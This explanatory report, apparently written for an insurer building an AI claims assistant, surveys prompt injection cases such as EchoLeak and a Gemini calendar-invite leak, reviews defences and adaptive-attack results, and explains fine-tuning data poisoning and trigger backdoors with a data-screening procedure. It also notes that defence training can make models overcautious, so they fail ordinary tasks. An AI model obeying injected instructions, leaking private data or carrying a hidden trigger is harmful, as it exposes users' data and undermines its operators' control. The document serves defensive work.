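*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's fix to May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Ravia knew of no setting they could have used to prevent the attack beforehand. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included stripping certain links and embedded images from outside content. This closes the route Aim Labs used, but it doesn't make the model any better at telling the text of an email from an instruction.

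Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair only in the sense that it worked on a product in commercial use, since the people who used it were researchers. Microsoft reportedly knew of no attacks on customers. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, a stronger claim that is harder to establish because an attack designed to leave no visible sign could have gone unnoticed.

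### The Gemini calendar invitation

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed a similar attack on Gemini, which can read and manage a user's Google Calendar. The attacker sent the user a meeting invitation with an instruction in its description. The instruction had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini read every relevant event, including the attacker's. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo as saying that the instruction was "plausible as a user request", so a filter that looked for suspicious phrases had little to detect. As in EchoLeak, the assistant had legitimate access to the private data, in this case the user's other meetings.

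This attack instead sent the data out through a normal calendar function. Gemini created a new event and wrote a summary of the private meetings in its description, while giving the user a harmless reply. Miggo told the security news site The Hacker News that in many company calendars the attacker could see the new event. Because the data never passed through a suspicious link or an unfamiliar server, a list of approved web domains would not have stopped the leak.

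Google confirmed the flaw and addressed it. SecurityWeek and The Hacker News both took their accounts of the method from Miggo, and neither reports that real attackers used the flaw.

### Three conditions for data theft

Both attacks needed three things in the same session: private data the model could read, text from an outsider, and a way to send the data where the outsider could see it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned users against combining tools that together provide all three. Willison (2025) had described EchoLeak in the same terms a few days earlier.

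Even when all three conditions are met, a theft still requires the model to follow the outsider's text. But Damianakis and Psounis describe a working assumption among practitioners that the model's own behaviour can't make this combination safe. The claims assistant meets all three conditions when it handles the burst pipe, because it opens a claim record, reads a plumber's invoice and sends an email.

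Private data and untrusted text are fairly easy to spot, but the exits through which data can leave are easy to miss. These include any image the application displays, any link it produces, and any shared record it can write to. The reply on the screen is also an exit if the attacker is the user. For example, a claimant could type an instruction and read somebody else's data in the reply, as long as the assistant can open that person's claim.

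Data can also leave from the provider's machines. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers sent a crafted email to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which passed inbox data to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from the provider's service, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its own computers might have shown nothing. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

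Memory can carry untrusted text from one session into another. The model can save an outsider's text in a note in March and read it in April, in a session where it also has access to private data and an email tool. When the insurer checks whether a session meets the three conditions, it should therefore count stored notes as untrusted text unless it knows who wrote them.

The conditions also cover only data theft. In July 2025, an update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, included a prompt that instructed it to delete files and shut down cloud servers, according to Help Net Security. That kind of damage requires neither private data nor a way to send data out. If the insurer removed the email tool from the claims assistant, a doctored invoice could no longer make the assistant email out a medical report, but it could still lead the assistant to tell a claimant that the claim had gone through.

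## Limiting what injected text can do

The insurer can try to make the model less likely to follow instructions in an invoice, or it can build the application so that the model can do little harm if it does follow them. Changes to the model's behaviour are easier to add but give no guarantee, since they depend on a model to recognise the attack. Restrictions in the application take more design work and make it less flexible, but ordinary software enforces them whatever the model reads.

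### Marking, training and classifiers

The easiest defence to add is to mark text by how far the model should trust it. With Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, the application puts special markers around passages and tells the model how to treat the marked text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model doesn't read the attacker's text last. Both need only a few lines of code and some extra tokens per request.

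An attacker can imitate plain markers, for example by typing a fake end to the invoice and then a new instruction that appears to come from the insurer. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) proposes giving each passage a cryptographic signature that only the application can produce. A gateway rejects any prompt that contains a forged signature. In tests on models from two providers, successful injections fell from 260 out of 300 to none. But the signature only shows where a passage came from. The model still has to ignore instructions in passages marked "untrusted", and Peh could only ask it to do so in the prompt. The tests also left out instructions in retrieved documents, which are much closer to the insurer's problem.

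Providers can train the model to resist injected instructions. Some training teaches it to rank instructions by their source, as in OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. Other methods show the model documents that contain injections and reward it for completing the user's task anyway. The customer gets this protection with the model, but can't inspect or adjust it. The training can also make a model overcautious, so that it stops work when a document merely looks suspicious. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model trained on attacks completed as few as 15 of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39 before the training.

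A more radical change would build the source of each token into the model. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) give every token one of four origin labels, from the operator's instructions down to outside content. Their altered model uses these labels when computing how much one token influences another, and strongly reduces the influence of outside content on the assistant's own output. They report attack success rates near zero and say the model also withstood attackers with full access to it. The method requires new weights, so only a provider could offer it.

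The insurer can install a classifier without the provider's help. This separate model scores text as safe or suspicious, either before the main model reads it or after the main model answers. In He and colleagues' tests, filters such as PromptGuard and PIGuard discarded the whole document when they flagged something, including the parts the assistant needed. Under one attack, PromptGuard cut the attacker's success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, but the assistant finished only 16.19% of its tasks, compared with 31.90% with no defence.

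DataSentinel and MELON detect injections by checking whether a model follows instructions in the document. DataSentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret phrase while it reads the document, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the second run produces the same tool call, the call probably came from the document. These checks can be slow. In one group of office tasks, an average run took 4.4 seconds without a defence, 8.9 with MELON and 43.8 with DataSentinel.

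### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that beat twelve defences: three based on prompts, three based on training, four filters and two traps. In each round, an attack program proposed new wordings, scored how close each came to success, and used the scores to write the next batch.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Against MELON, they succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know its design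 and 95% when the attacker did.

Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary business text. Some presented the attacker's action as a routine step that company policy required before the user's task. A filter can hardly flag such sentences without also flagging many legitimate documents.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. Collectively, they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A defence that survives automated testing may therefore still fail against human attackers.

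These rates don't predict how often a dishonest repairer would get past the insurer's defences. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large computing budgets, and in the filter tests they gave the attack program the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A repairer who sends in an invoice sees no score and perhaps no reply. But the repairer could rent the same base model and practise the attack on it first. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which seems right, provided the insurer doesn't give the assistant more access because a filter is running.

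None of the twelve defences separated the model that takes actions from text written by attackers, so these results are not evidence against designs that do.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

A defence that stops 98% of attack messages may still fail against a persistent attacker, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In two public competitions that Damianakis and Psounis analysed, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, an attacker would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a more than 99% chance in 250. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and some targets may resist everything.

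*PISmith* (2026) shows the same gap between fixed and persistent attacks. It describes an attack generator trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for outputs that succeed. Every fixed attack in the comparison failed against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from a family with built-in defences against injection. The generator succeeded 95% of the time, with at most ten attempts per case.

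He and colleagues gave two search programs about 250 attempts on each of 40 tasks. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained on the instruction hierarchy, failed on 37 of the 40 under the stronger search. That figure probably overstates the risk on a typical task. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* points out that the researchers chose these 40 because an unprotected model had already failed on them under simple attacks.

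Providers publish a safety report, usually called a system card, with a new model. If the card gives a success rate for injection attacks, the insurer should check how many attempts the testers allowed, whether the attacks adapted, and whether the testers used safeguards that the insurer's own deployment would lack.

### When more training attacks protect less

Providers often harden a model by attacking it themselves, collecting the injections that work, and training the model on them. He et al. tested whether a larger collection gives better protection. They ran two attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found more working attacks than RL-Hammer against both small models they used. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 and RL-Hammer found 4,282.

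The researchers then trained each model on each collection by two methods, reinforcement learning and supervised training (in which the model copies correct actions). Afterwards they attacked the trained models in three new ways. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
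|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four tests, but only the gap in the top row is large, and a difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance. Size itself doesn't seem to be the problem. A third collection, which He and colleagues built with their own system, PIPETTE, was the largest for both models and gave the best protection in all four tests, with between one and eight tasks hijacked.

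They attribute the difference mainly to repetition. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as telling the assistant that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse that trick. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety but measure it by wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its generator could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist only a few techniques.

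PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the generator an extra reward for a successful attack that the collection doesn't yet explain. It then trains the model, before it acts, to look for any attempt in the latest document to redirect the task and to check that each planned tool call serves the user's request. With about 250 attempts per task, attackers hijacked the hardened models on at most 4 of the 40 tasks. The models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

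PIPETTE probably hasn't been tested against the strongest attackers yet. The search programs used a small attacker model and no methods designed specifically to attack PIPETTE. The same searches succeeded against Meta SecAlign on at most 12.5% of tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. The two tests differed in tasks and setup, but such a wide gap suggests that the searches were much weaker than Nasr and colleagues' attacks.

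The insurer can't apply PIPETTE to a hosted model because the method needs access to the weights. But it can ask its provider Help Net Security's questions: how many distinct techniques the testing covered, how well the model resisted hundreds of attempts, and how often it still completed its tasks.

### Separating the planner from the reader

A stronger design keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Simon Willison proposed using two models for this in 2023, and Google DeepMind's CaMeL added a way to track where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

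1. A planner model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls and their order. It never sees the untrusted documents.
2. A reader model, which has no tools, extracts specific information from a document, such as a name or an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the reader's answer as a value, which the planner doesn't read as an instruction.
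4. The software attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written in code checks the values and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

The last two steps matter because separation alone doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data the program uses. Suppose the planner writes a program to find Bob's email address in a set of messages and send him a note. An attacker who can write one of the messages can't add a new action, but might get the reader to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then run as written and send the note to the attacker. Because the software recorded that the address came from an untrusted source, a rule can stop the email.

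CaMeL applies its rules while the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program beforehand. One of their rules for payments reads:

`AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))`

"AG" means "at every point on every possible path through the program", so under this rule the program must never send money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. A value calculated from several others takes the least trusted label among them, so an attacker's false amount stays untrusted even after the program adds tax to it. If the check fails, the planner receives an example of the unsafe path and can write a new program before any tool runs. Because the check simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

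He et al. measured the drawbacks of these restrictions on Qwen3-4B. The table averages the results of five fixed attacks. The last column comes from a separate run of 97 tasks without attacks.

| Defence | Injections that succeeded | User tasks finished under attack | User tasks finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
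| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

Without attacks, CaMeL finished 56 of the 97 tasks, four fewer than the undefended model. On Llama-8B it finished 40, one more than the undefended model. The loss in completed tasks was larger under attack, partly because CaMeL can block legitimate calls that depend on what a document contains. These results come from the developers of a competing defence. Both models were so small that they failed many tasks even without CaMeL, so a stronger planner might do better.

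PIPETTE has the best figures in the table, but the table covers only fixed attacks. PIPETTE's protection is a learned tendency that new wording might overcome. In CaMeL, text in an invoice cannot add a step to a plan the planner has already written, however it is worded, but it can still change the values the plan uses.

CaMeL is an imperfect fit for the claims assistant because it treats the user's request as trustworthy. The insurer's users are members of the public, and a dishonest claimant could ask the planner directly for someone else's record. The insurer therefore also has to limit which records the assistant's credentials can open.

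### Fixed plans and withdrawn tools

When the plan is fixed before the model reads anything untrusted, software can also remove tools that the rest of the plan doesn't need. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses proof-checking software to compare such designs.

A comparison needs a definition of a leak, which is difficult because a useful assistant discloses some data on purpose. Dongol compares the assistant with an imaginary reference assistant that follows the same plan under the same controls, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The design is secure if, whenever an attacker can use the real assistant's messages to distinguish two possible values of a secret, some input would also have let the attacker distinguish them through the reference assistant.

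For example, a calendar assistant might send its owner's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injection makes it do this, Dongol doesn't count it as a leak, since a genuine request would have obtained the same information. If the injection obtains a password reset code, the design fails, because no meeting request would have produced one.

Dongol's main theorem is that any fixed plan is secure by this definition if, when the model first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. If the assistant reads an email and loses its sending tool only later, an injection in the email can use the tool in between.

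The theorem covers injections that each cause a single tool call, and it assumes the model doesn't use a secret to decide when to follow an injection. It doesn't cover an injection that overwrites a value the plan sends later. It also assumes displaying an answer has no effect an attacker can see. EchoLeak would have broken that assumption, because Copilot's answer made the browser fetch an image. A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations doesn't count as a trusted source, so the setup in the Gemini attack doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

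Dongol proves or disproves security for 25 small example agents, which isolate particular mechanisms and aren't complete products. An agent that refuses every action would also count as secure, so a customer has to test separately whether the design can still do its job.

In the burst-pipe claim, withdrawing the email tool after the assistant reads the invoice would stop an attacker from stealing a medical report by email, but it would also block the email the claimant asked for. The insurer could restore the tool in a fresh session, as long as the model retains nothing from the invoice. Otherwise, the insurer has to restrict what the email tool can do or have a person approve each email.

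### Human approval

Dongol shows that an approval can fail if it covers too much. For example, if an employee approves a reply and the software records this as permission to send one email, an injection could use that permission first to send private data. The software would then refuse to send the approved reply.

Approving the exact call is much safer. The software records the approved recipient and text and sends an email only if both match, so an injected call succeeds only if it is identical to the approved one. An attacker who can observe the precise timing might still learn whether a secret matched the approved text, but this is a minor risk for something as long as a medical report.

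The approval screen should show the actual tool call, including the full address and any attachments. A summary written by the model isn't enough, because injected text can influence it too. In the Gemini calendar attack, the user saw a harmless reply while the assistant copied private meetings into a new event.

Dongol's proofs treat the approval as trustworthy, but people make mistakes, especially when they have a lot to approve. If 5% of the insurer's 20,000 daily requests needed approval and each approval took a minute, staff would spend a total of almost 17 hours a day on them. They would probably stop reading closely after the first few hundred routine emails. The insurer should therefore reserve approval for unusual actions, such as writing to a new address or attaching a medical document, and let software handle the rest.

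### One invoice through the redesigned assistant

The insurer can combine a separate reader, a fixed plan and a restricted email tool. Suppose a plumber's invoice contains hidden instructions for the assistant to open other people's claims and email them to an outside address. The invoice also lists a £480 repair at £4,800.

1. **The application identifies the claim.** It takes the claim number from the claimant's login, so neither the question nor the invoice can select another record.
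2. **The application follows a fixed plan.** For this type of request, it opens the claim, extracts details from the uploaded document, compares them with the list of required documents, and emails the claimant about anything missing.
3. **The reader model processes the invoice.** It has no tools and can't see the claim record. It may return only a document type from a set list, an invoice number, a date and an amount. The software rejects a sentence in the amount field or a document type that isn't on the list.
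4. **The application prepares the email.** It takes the recipient from the claim record and builds the text from the list of missing documents. It also takes the status of the claim from the record.

The theft fails even if the reader follows the hidden text completely. The reader can't open another claim, none of the fields can carry the instruction to a model with tools, and the email code never takes an address from the invoice. The hidden text also can't make the assistant report that the claim has gone through, because the status comes from elsewhere.

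This protection depends on keeping the fields narrow. If the insurer added a free-text field for the plumber's description of the work, and another model later read it alongside private data, the injected instruction could reach that model. The insurer also has to verify the email address in the claim record. Otherwise an attacker could change the address first, and the assistant, working as designed, would send the email there.

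Claimants also lose some flexibility, because the assistant could no longer tell them what the plumber thinks caused the leak. The insurer could let the reader answer such questions and show its replies only to the claimant, as plain text without links or images. A reply might be false, but it couldn't trigger an action.

The false amount still passes, because £4,800 is a valid number. The hidden text might have made the reader return it, or the plumber might have printed it on the invoice, and the software can't distinguish the two cases. Dongol's proofs don't help because they cover only leaks. The payment rule from Nikolaou and colleagues would block the amount, but it would also block the amount on every honest invoice, since those come from outside too.

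The insurer can use that rule to decide which amounts need checking. The software could label the figure as unverified and compare it with the claimant's own estimate or the usual price of the repair. If the difference is large, the software should send the figure and the original invoice to a claims handler, who can't tell from the extracted number alone whether the reader copied it correctly.

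## Screening fine-tuning data before upload

A poisoned training letter changes the model itself, whereas a doctored invoice usually affects only one session. What the model learns from the insurer's 8,000 letters influences its replies to every claimant, and the insurer can't remove an individual letter's effect from the weights afterward. The insurer should therefore first decide whether the assistant needs fine-tuning at all.

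### Fine-tuning or a longer prompt

Google Cloud advises customers to find the best prompt first and to fine-tune only if they need better performance or still see recurring errors. Fine-tuning works best when a customer has at least about 100 good examples and wants a consistent format or tone. It also shortens prompts, because the application no longer has to include examples in every request.

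The insurer mainly wants its letters to sound right. Three or four sample letters in the system prompt might be enough, and staff could correct a bad sample within minutes. Facts such as policy terms fit better in documents that the application looks up, because it can check who is asking before it adds a document to the context. It can't make that check for facts the model learned in fine-tuning. Samples in a prompt can leak too, so the insurer should invent the people in them.

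Shorter prompts may also save less than expected. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, running a tuned model costs 1.5 times the base price from Gemini 3 onwards, so tuning reduces the running cost only if it cuts token use by more than a third.

### What providers offer, keep and delete

If the insurer has tried prompting and its letters still read badly, it might fine-tune a model. It has fewer providers to choose from than a year ago, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can't start. On 2 July, OpenAI also excluded those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers can't create new fine-tuning jobs.

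Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will retire the main GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the retirement date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. An OpenAI customer that discovers a poisoned letter in February 2027 will therefore be unable to train a clean replacement there, so it should check now that its application works acceptably with an untuned model.

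Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning, tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning. It lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for reinforcement learning, which customers can also apply after supervised tuning. Microsoft has offered fine-tuning through Azure, but customers should check which models it currently covers.

OpenAI keeps uploaded training files and the records of fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, though a customer can set a file to expire automatically. It holds abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Zero Data Retention, which lets approved customers keep most content out of storage, doesn't cover training files or fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI doesn't train its own models on API data by default, but organisations can opt in to sharing their fine-tuning data. The insurer should check that nobody has turned on sharing for the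 project or the whole organisation.

Google's service reads the training set from a Cloud Storage address, as Google Cloud's *Tuning API* describes, so the customer's storage settings largely determine who can change or delete that copy. Google promises in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* not to train models on customers' data without their permission or instruction. The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* makes a similar promise about base models and states that customers can delete their training data at any time.

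Deleting a fine-tuning file after training doesn't remove what the model learned from it. That information is usually stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the provider runs together with a shared base model from Google Cloud or another company, and deleting the file doesn't change the adapter.

### How an attacker could write into the training set

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the reply the model should learn to give. An attacker who wants a particular cue to trigger a particular response has to influence both the input and the reply, and not every way of tampering with the training data allows that.

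| Route | What the attacker can write | What the attack depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from customers | The input only | Staff having answered the attacker's letters in a useful way |
| User feedback | The input, plus a good rating for a chosen reply | A script that turns highly rated chats into training examples |
| Scraped text | Pages the insurer later copies | Knowing which pages it will copy, and when |
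| Labelling contractor | Both halves | A dishonest worker, or an intruder in the contractor's systems |
| Writable storage bucket | Anything in the file, even after review | Loose permissions or a stolen login |

Submitting prompts that end up in the fine-tuning data gives an attacker less influence than it looks, because the attacker can't write the assistant's replies. User feedback is more dangerous because the attacker can coax a bad reply out of the assistant and then rate it highly. If nobody reads the rated chats, the attacker has in effect chosen both the prompt and the reply.

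A customer who scrapes fine-tuning data in bulk faces much the same poisoning risk as the model's maker. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. They add that an attacker might also reach fine-tuning data through outside contractors, though researchers know less about how practical this would be. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, find that attack research most often assumes the attacker can already add training examples. Much of the literature therefore describes what happens after an attacker gains access, with less evidence on how often attackers could gain it.

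The storage bucket deserves attention even if the insurer trusts its staff and contractors, because reviewing the file doesn't help if someone can replace it between the review and the start of training.

### Poisoned examples and hidden triggers

An attacker usually wants the poisoned model to behave normally until its input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Suppose 80 of the insurer's letters mention an obscure plumbing certificate, and each reply tells the claimant that no inspection is necessary. The tuned model may learn to say the same when a new letter mentions the certificate. An employee who tests the model on ordinary claims would notice nothing, because none of them mentions the certificate.

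A trigger can be an odd word, but Li and colleagues also describe triggers made from long text templates, topics, and cues that carry over between languages. A topic is particularly hard to spot, since 80 letters could all be about storm damage in one village without sharing an unusual phrase. The behaviour that a trigger causes can also be subtle. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which about 100 poisoned examples made a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. A similar attack might make the assistant write coldly about a competitor's repairs.

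Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training without any trigger. Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless examples could do this in models already trained to follow instructions. Screening can't rule that out, so the insurer also needs to test the model's behaviour after training.

### How few examples are enough

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model regardless of its size. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which makes bigger models look safer because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

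The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each standard run used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which began like an ordinary document, then contained a trigger followed by several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They also halved and doubled the amount of text for the two smaller models and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

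Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, so the minimum number of documents for this attack lies between 100 and 250.

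The 250-document result concerns a model's original training, which the provider carries out. The researchers also ran fine-tuning experiments, which are closer to the insurer's case. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small public model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

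The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, this time to answer in German after a trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training examples, the attack passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The researchers fitted a formula to these results, where *n* is the size of the training set and *b* is the number of poisoned examples:

`success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)`

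According to the formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate when the training set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The formula's estimates of the total number needed are less reliable. It predicts an 80% success rate with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the range in the experiments, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

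The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example shifts the weights. With 1,000 examples, the attack needed about 20 poisoned ones at the highest rate tested and about 90 at the lowest. A lower rate would make the attack harder but wouldn't prevent it.

The threshold of 50 to 90 poisoned examples may not apply generally. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and switching to German is a simple behaviour. The researchers did not try to teach an assistant to misuse a tool, which might take more examples. They also controlled both halves of every poisoned example. In the Llama tests, poisoned examples placed only at the start of training mostly failed, because the clean data that followed weakened their effect.

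Further training can also weaken backdoors. When the team trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on at least 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the trigger's success rate fell below 30%. But the team knew which behaviour to correct, and an insurer wouldn't.

Even with these limits, the study undermines the idea that a large archive makes poisoning less likely to work. If 80 poisoned letters would work among 8,000, about the same number might well work among 80,000.

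### What a random check can miss

Suppose 80 of the 8,000 letters (1%) are poisoned, and an employee reads 100 chosen at random. Each letter has a 99% chance of being clean, so there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that all 100 are clean and the employee misses the poisoning.

The employee would have to read about 300 letters to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned letter (solving 0.99^m = 0.05, where *m* is the number of letters read). If only 50 letters were poisoned, the employee would have to read about 480.

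A reviewer may read a poisoned letter without recognising it, because a letter that mentions a certificate and waives an inspection looks like ordinary correspondence. The pattern appears only when someone compares several of these letters. If the reviewer recognised half of the poisoned letters they read, they would need to read about 600 letters in total for a 95% chance of catching one, or about 1,500 if they recognised one in five.

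Poisoned letters are much harder to find by sampling in a larger archive. If 80 of 80,000 letters are poisoned, the reviewer would have to draw about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is ten times as many as in the smaller archive, though the attacker does hardly any more work.

The insurer could instead use fewer letters. Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for supervised tuning, and teaching a writing style may not take many more. At two minutes each, reading 500 letters takes about 17 hours, compared with 267 hours for all 8,000. An attacker would have to supply 16% of the smaller set to include 80 poisoned letters, and someone reading every letter would have a fair chance of noticing them.

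### Why small, repetitive sets leak more

A smaller set is easier to screen, but the model may memorise more of it. Training makes each token in the example replies more probable. The model can use general patterns to predict much of a letter, such as that a date follows "Thank you for your letter of", but not a claimant's policy number or diagnosis. It can make those details more probable only by storing something about that particular letter.

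A detail that appears once in a huge training set may leave little trace in the model. Training usually passes over a small set several times, however, and Google's service adjusts the default number of passes to the size of the set. Repetition within the set increases the exposure further. If the archive contains 12 near-identical letters to one claimant about a long dispute, five passes would train the model on that person's name and injury 60 times.

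Another claimant might then extract the details by typing the opening of a standard letter and asking the assistant to continue. Limits on which records the assistant can open wouldn't prevent this, because it wouldn't need to open one. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack that recovered training data from models in commercial use, despite their safety training. How much a model tuned on insurance letters would reveal depends on its size and settings, which is another reason to test it before use.

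### Five controls, in order

The order matters because each step relies on the one before, and a change made after approval would undo the review.

1. **Record where each letter came from.** The record should give the source, the date, who wrote each half, and anyone who later edited it. The insurer should do this when it collects the letters, since it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. It should leave out any letter whose origin nobody can establish.

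2. **Remove personal data and duplicates.** Software can replace names, addresses and policy numbers with invented ones, but it may miss a rare illness that identifies someone in a small town. A person should read anything medical, or the insurer should drop it. Near-duplicates need as much attention as exact copies. Removing them reduces memorisation, and it also reduces 80 copies of a poisoned letter to one. An attacker can avoid this by varying the wording.

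3. **Review each source separately.** Suppose a contractor wrote 400 of the letters, including all 80 poisoned ones. A reviewer who picks letters from the whole archive faces the 1% rate, but one who picks from the contractor's batch faces 20% and needs only 14 letters for a 95% chance of drawing a poisoned one. The reviewer should also look for words or topics that keep appearing with the same unusual reply. Automated searches for odd text can help, though Souly and colleagues note that real data contains so many oddities that such searches raise false alarms.

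4. **Compute a hash of the approved file.** A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one letter produces a different one. The insurer should store it where people who can edit the data can't change it, and compare it again just before upload. If the provider reads the file from a storage bucket, the insurer should also block all changes to the bucket until training has finished, because someone could otherwise swap the file after the comparison. A matching hash shows only that this is the file the reviewers approved. If they overlooked a poisoned letter, the hash will still match.

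5. **Separate the right to edit data from the right to start a job.** The people who collect and correct letters should have no credentials for the provider's fine-tuning service. The person who starts the job should be able to read the approved file but not change it. A dishonest employee would then need a colleague's help or a stolen login to train on an unapproved file, though they could still try to get a poisoned letter past the reviewers.

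Once training ends, the insurer should delete its uploaded copy from the provider's systems. It should keep its own copy, together with the record of origin, for as long as the tuned model is in use. If the assistant starts waiving inspections, staff can search the archive for letters that may have caused it, see who supplied them, and remove them before using the archive to train the next model.

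## Testing a fine-tuned model before it is used

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer of the requests it should refuse, even when none of the training data is poisoned. Some users of fine-tuning interfaces deliberately train models to lose their safeguards. Catching either problem requires testing the finished model.

### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning changes the weights that a model's refusals depend on. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that both models then gave harmful answers more often on average.

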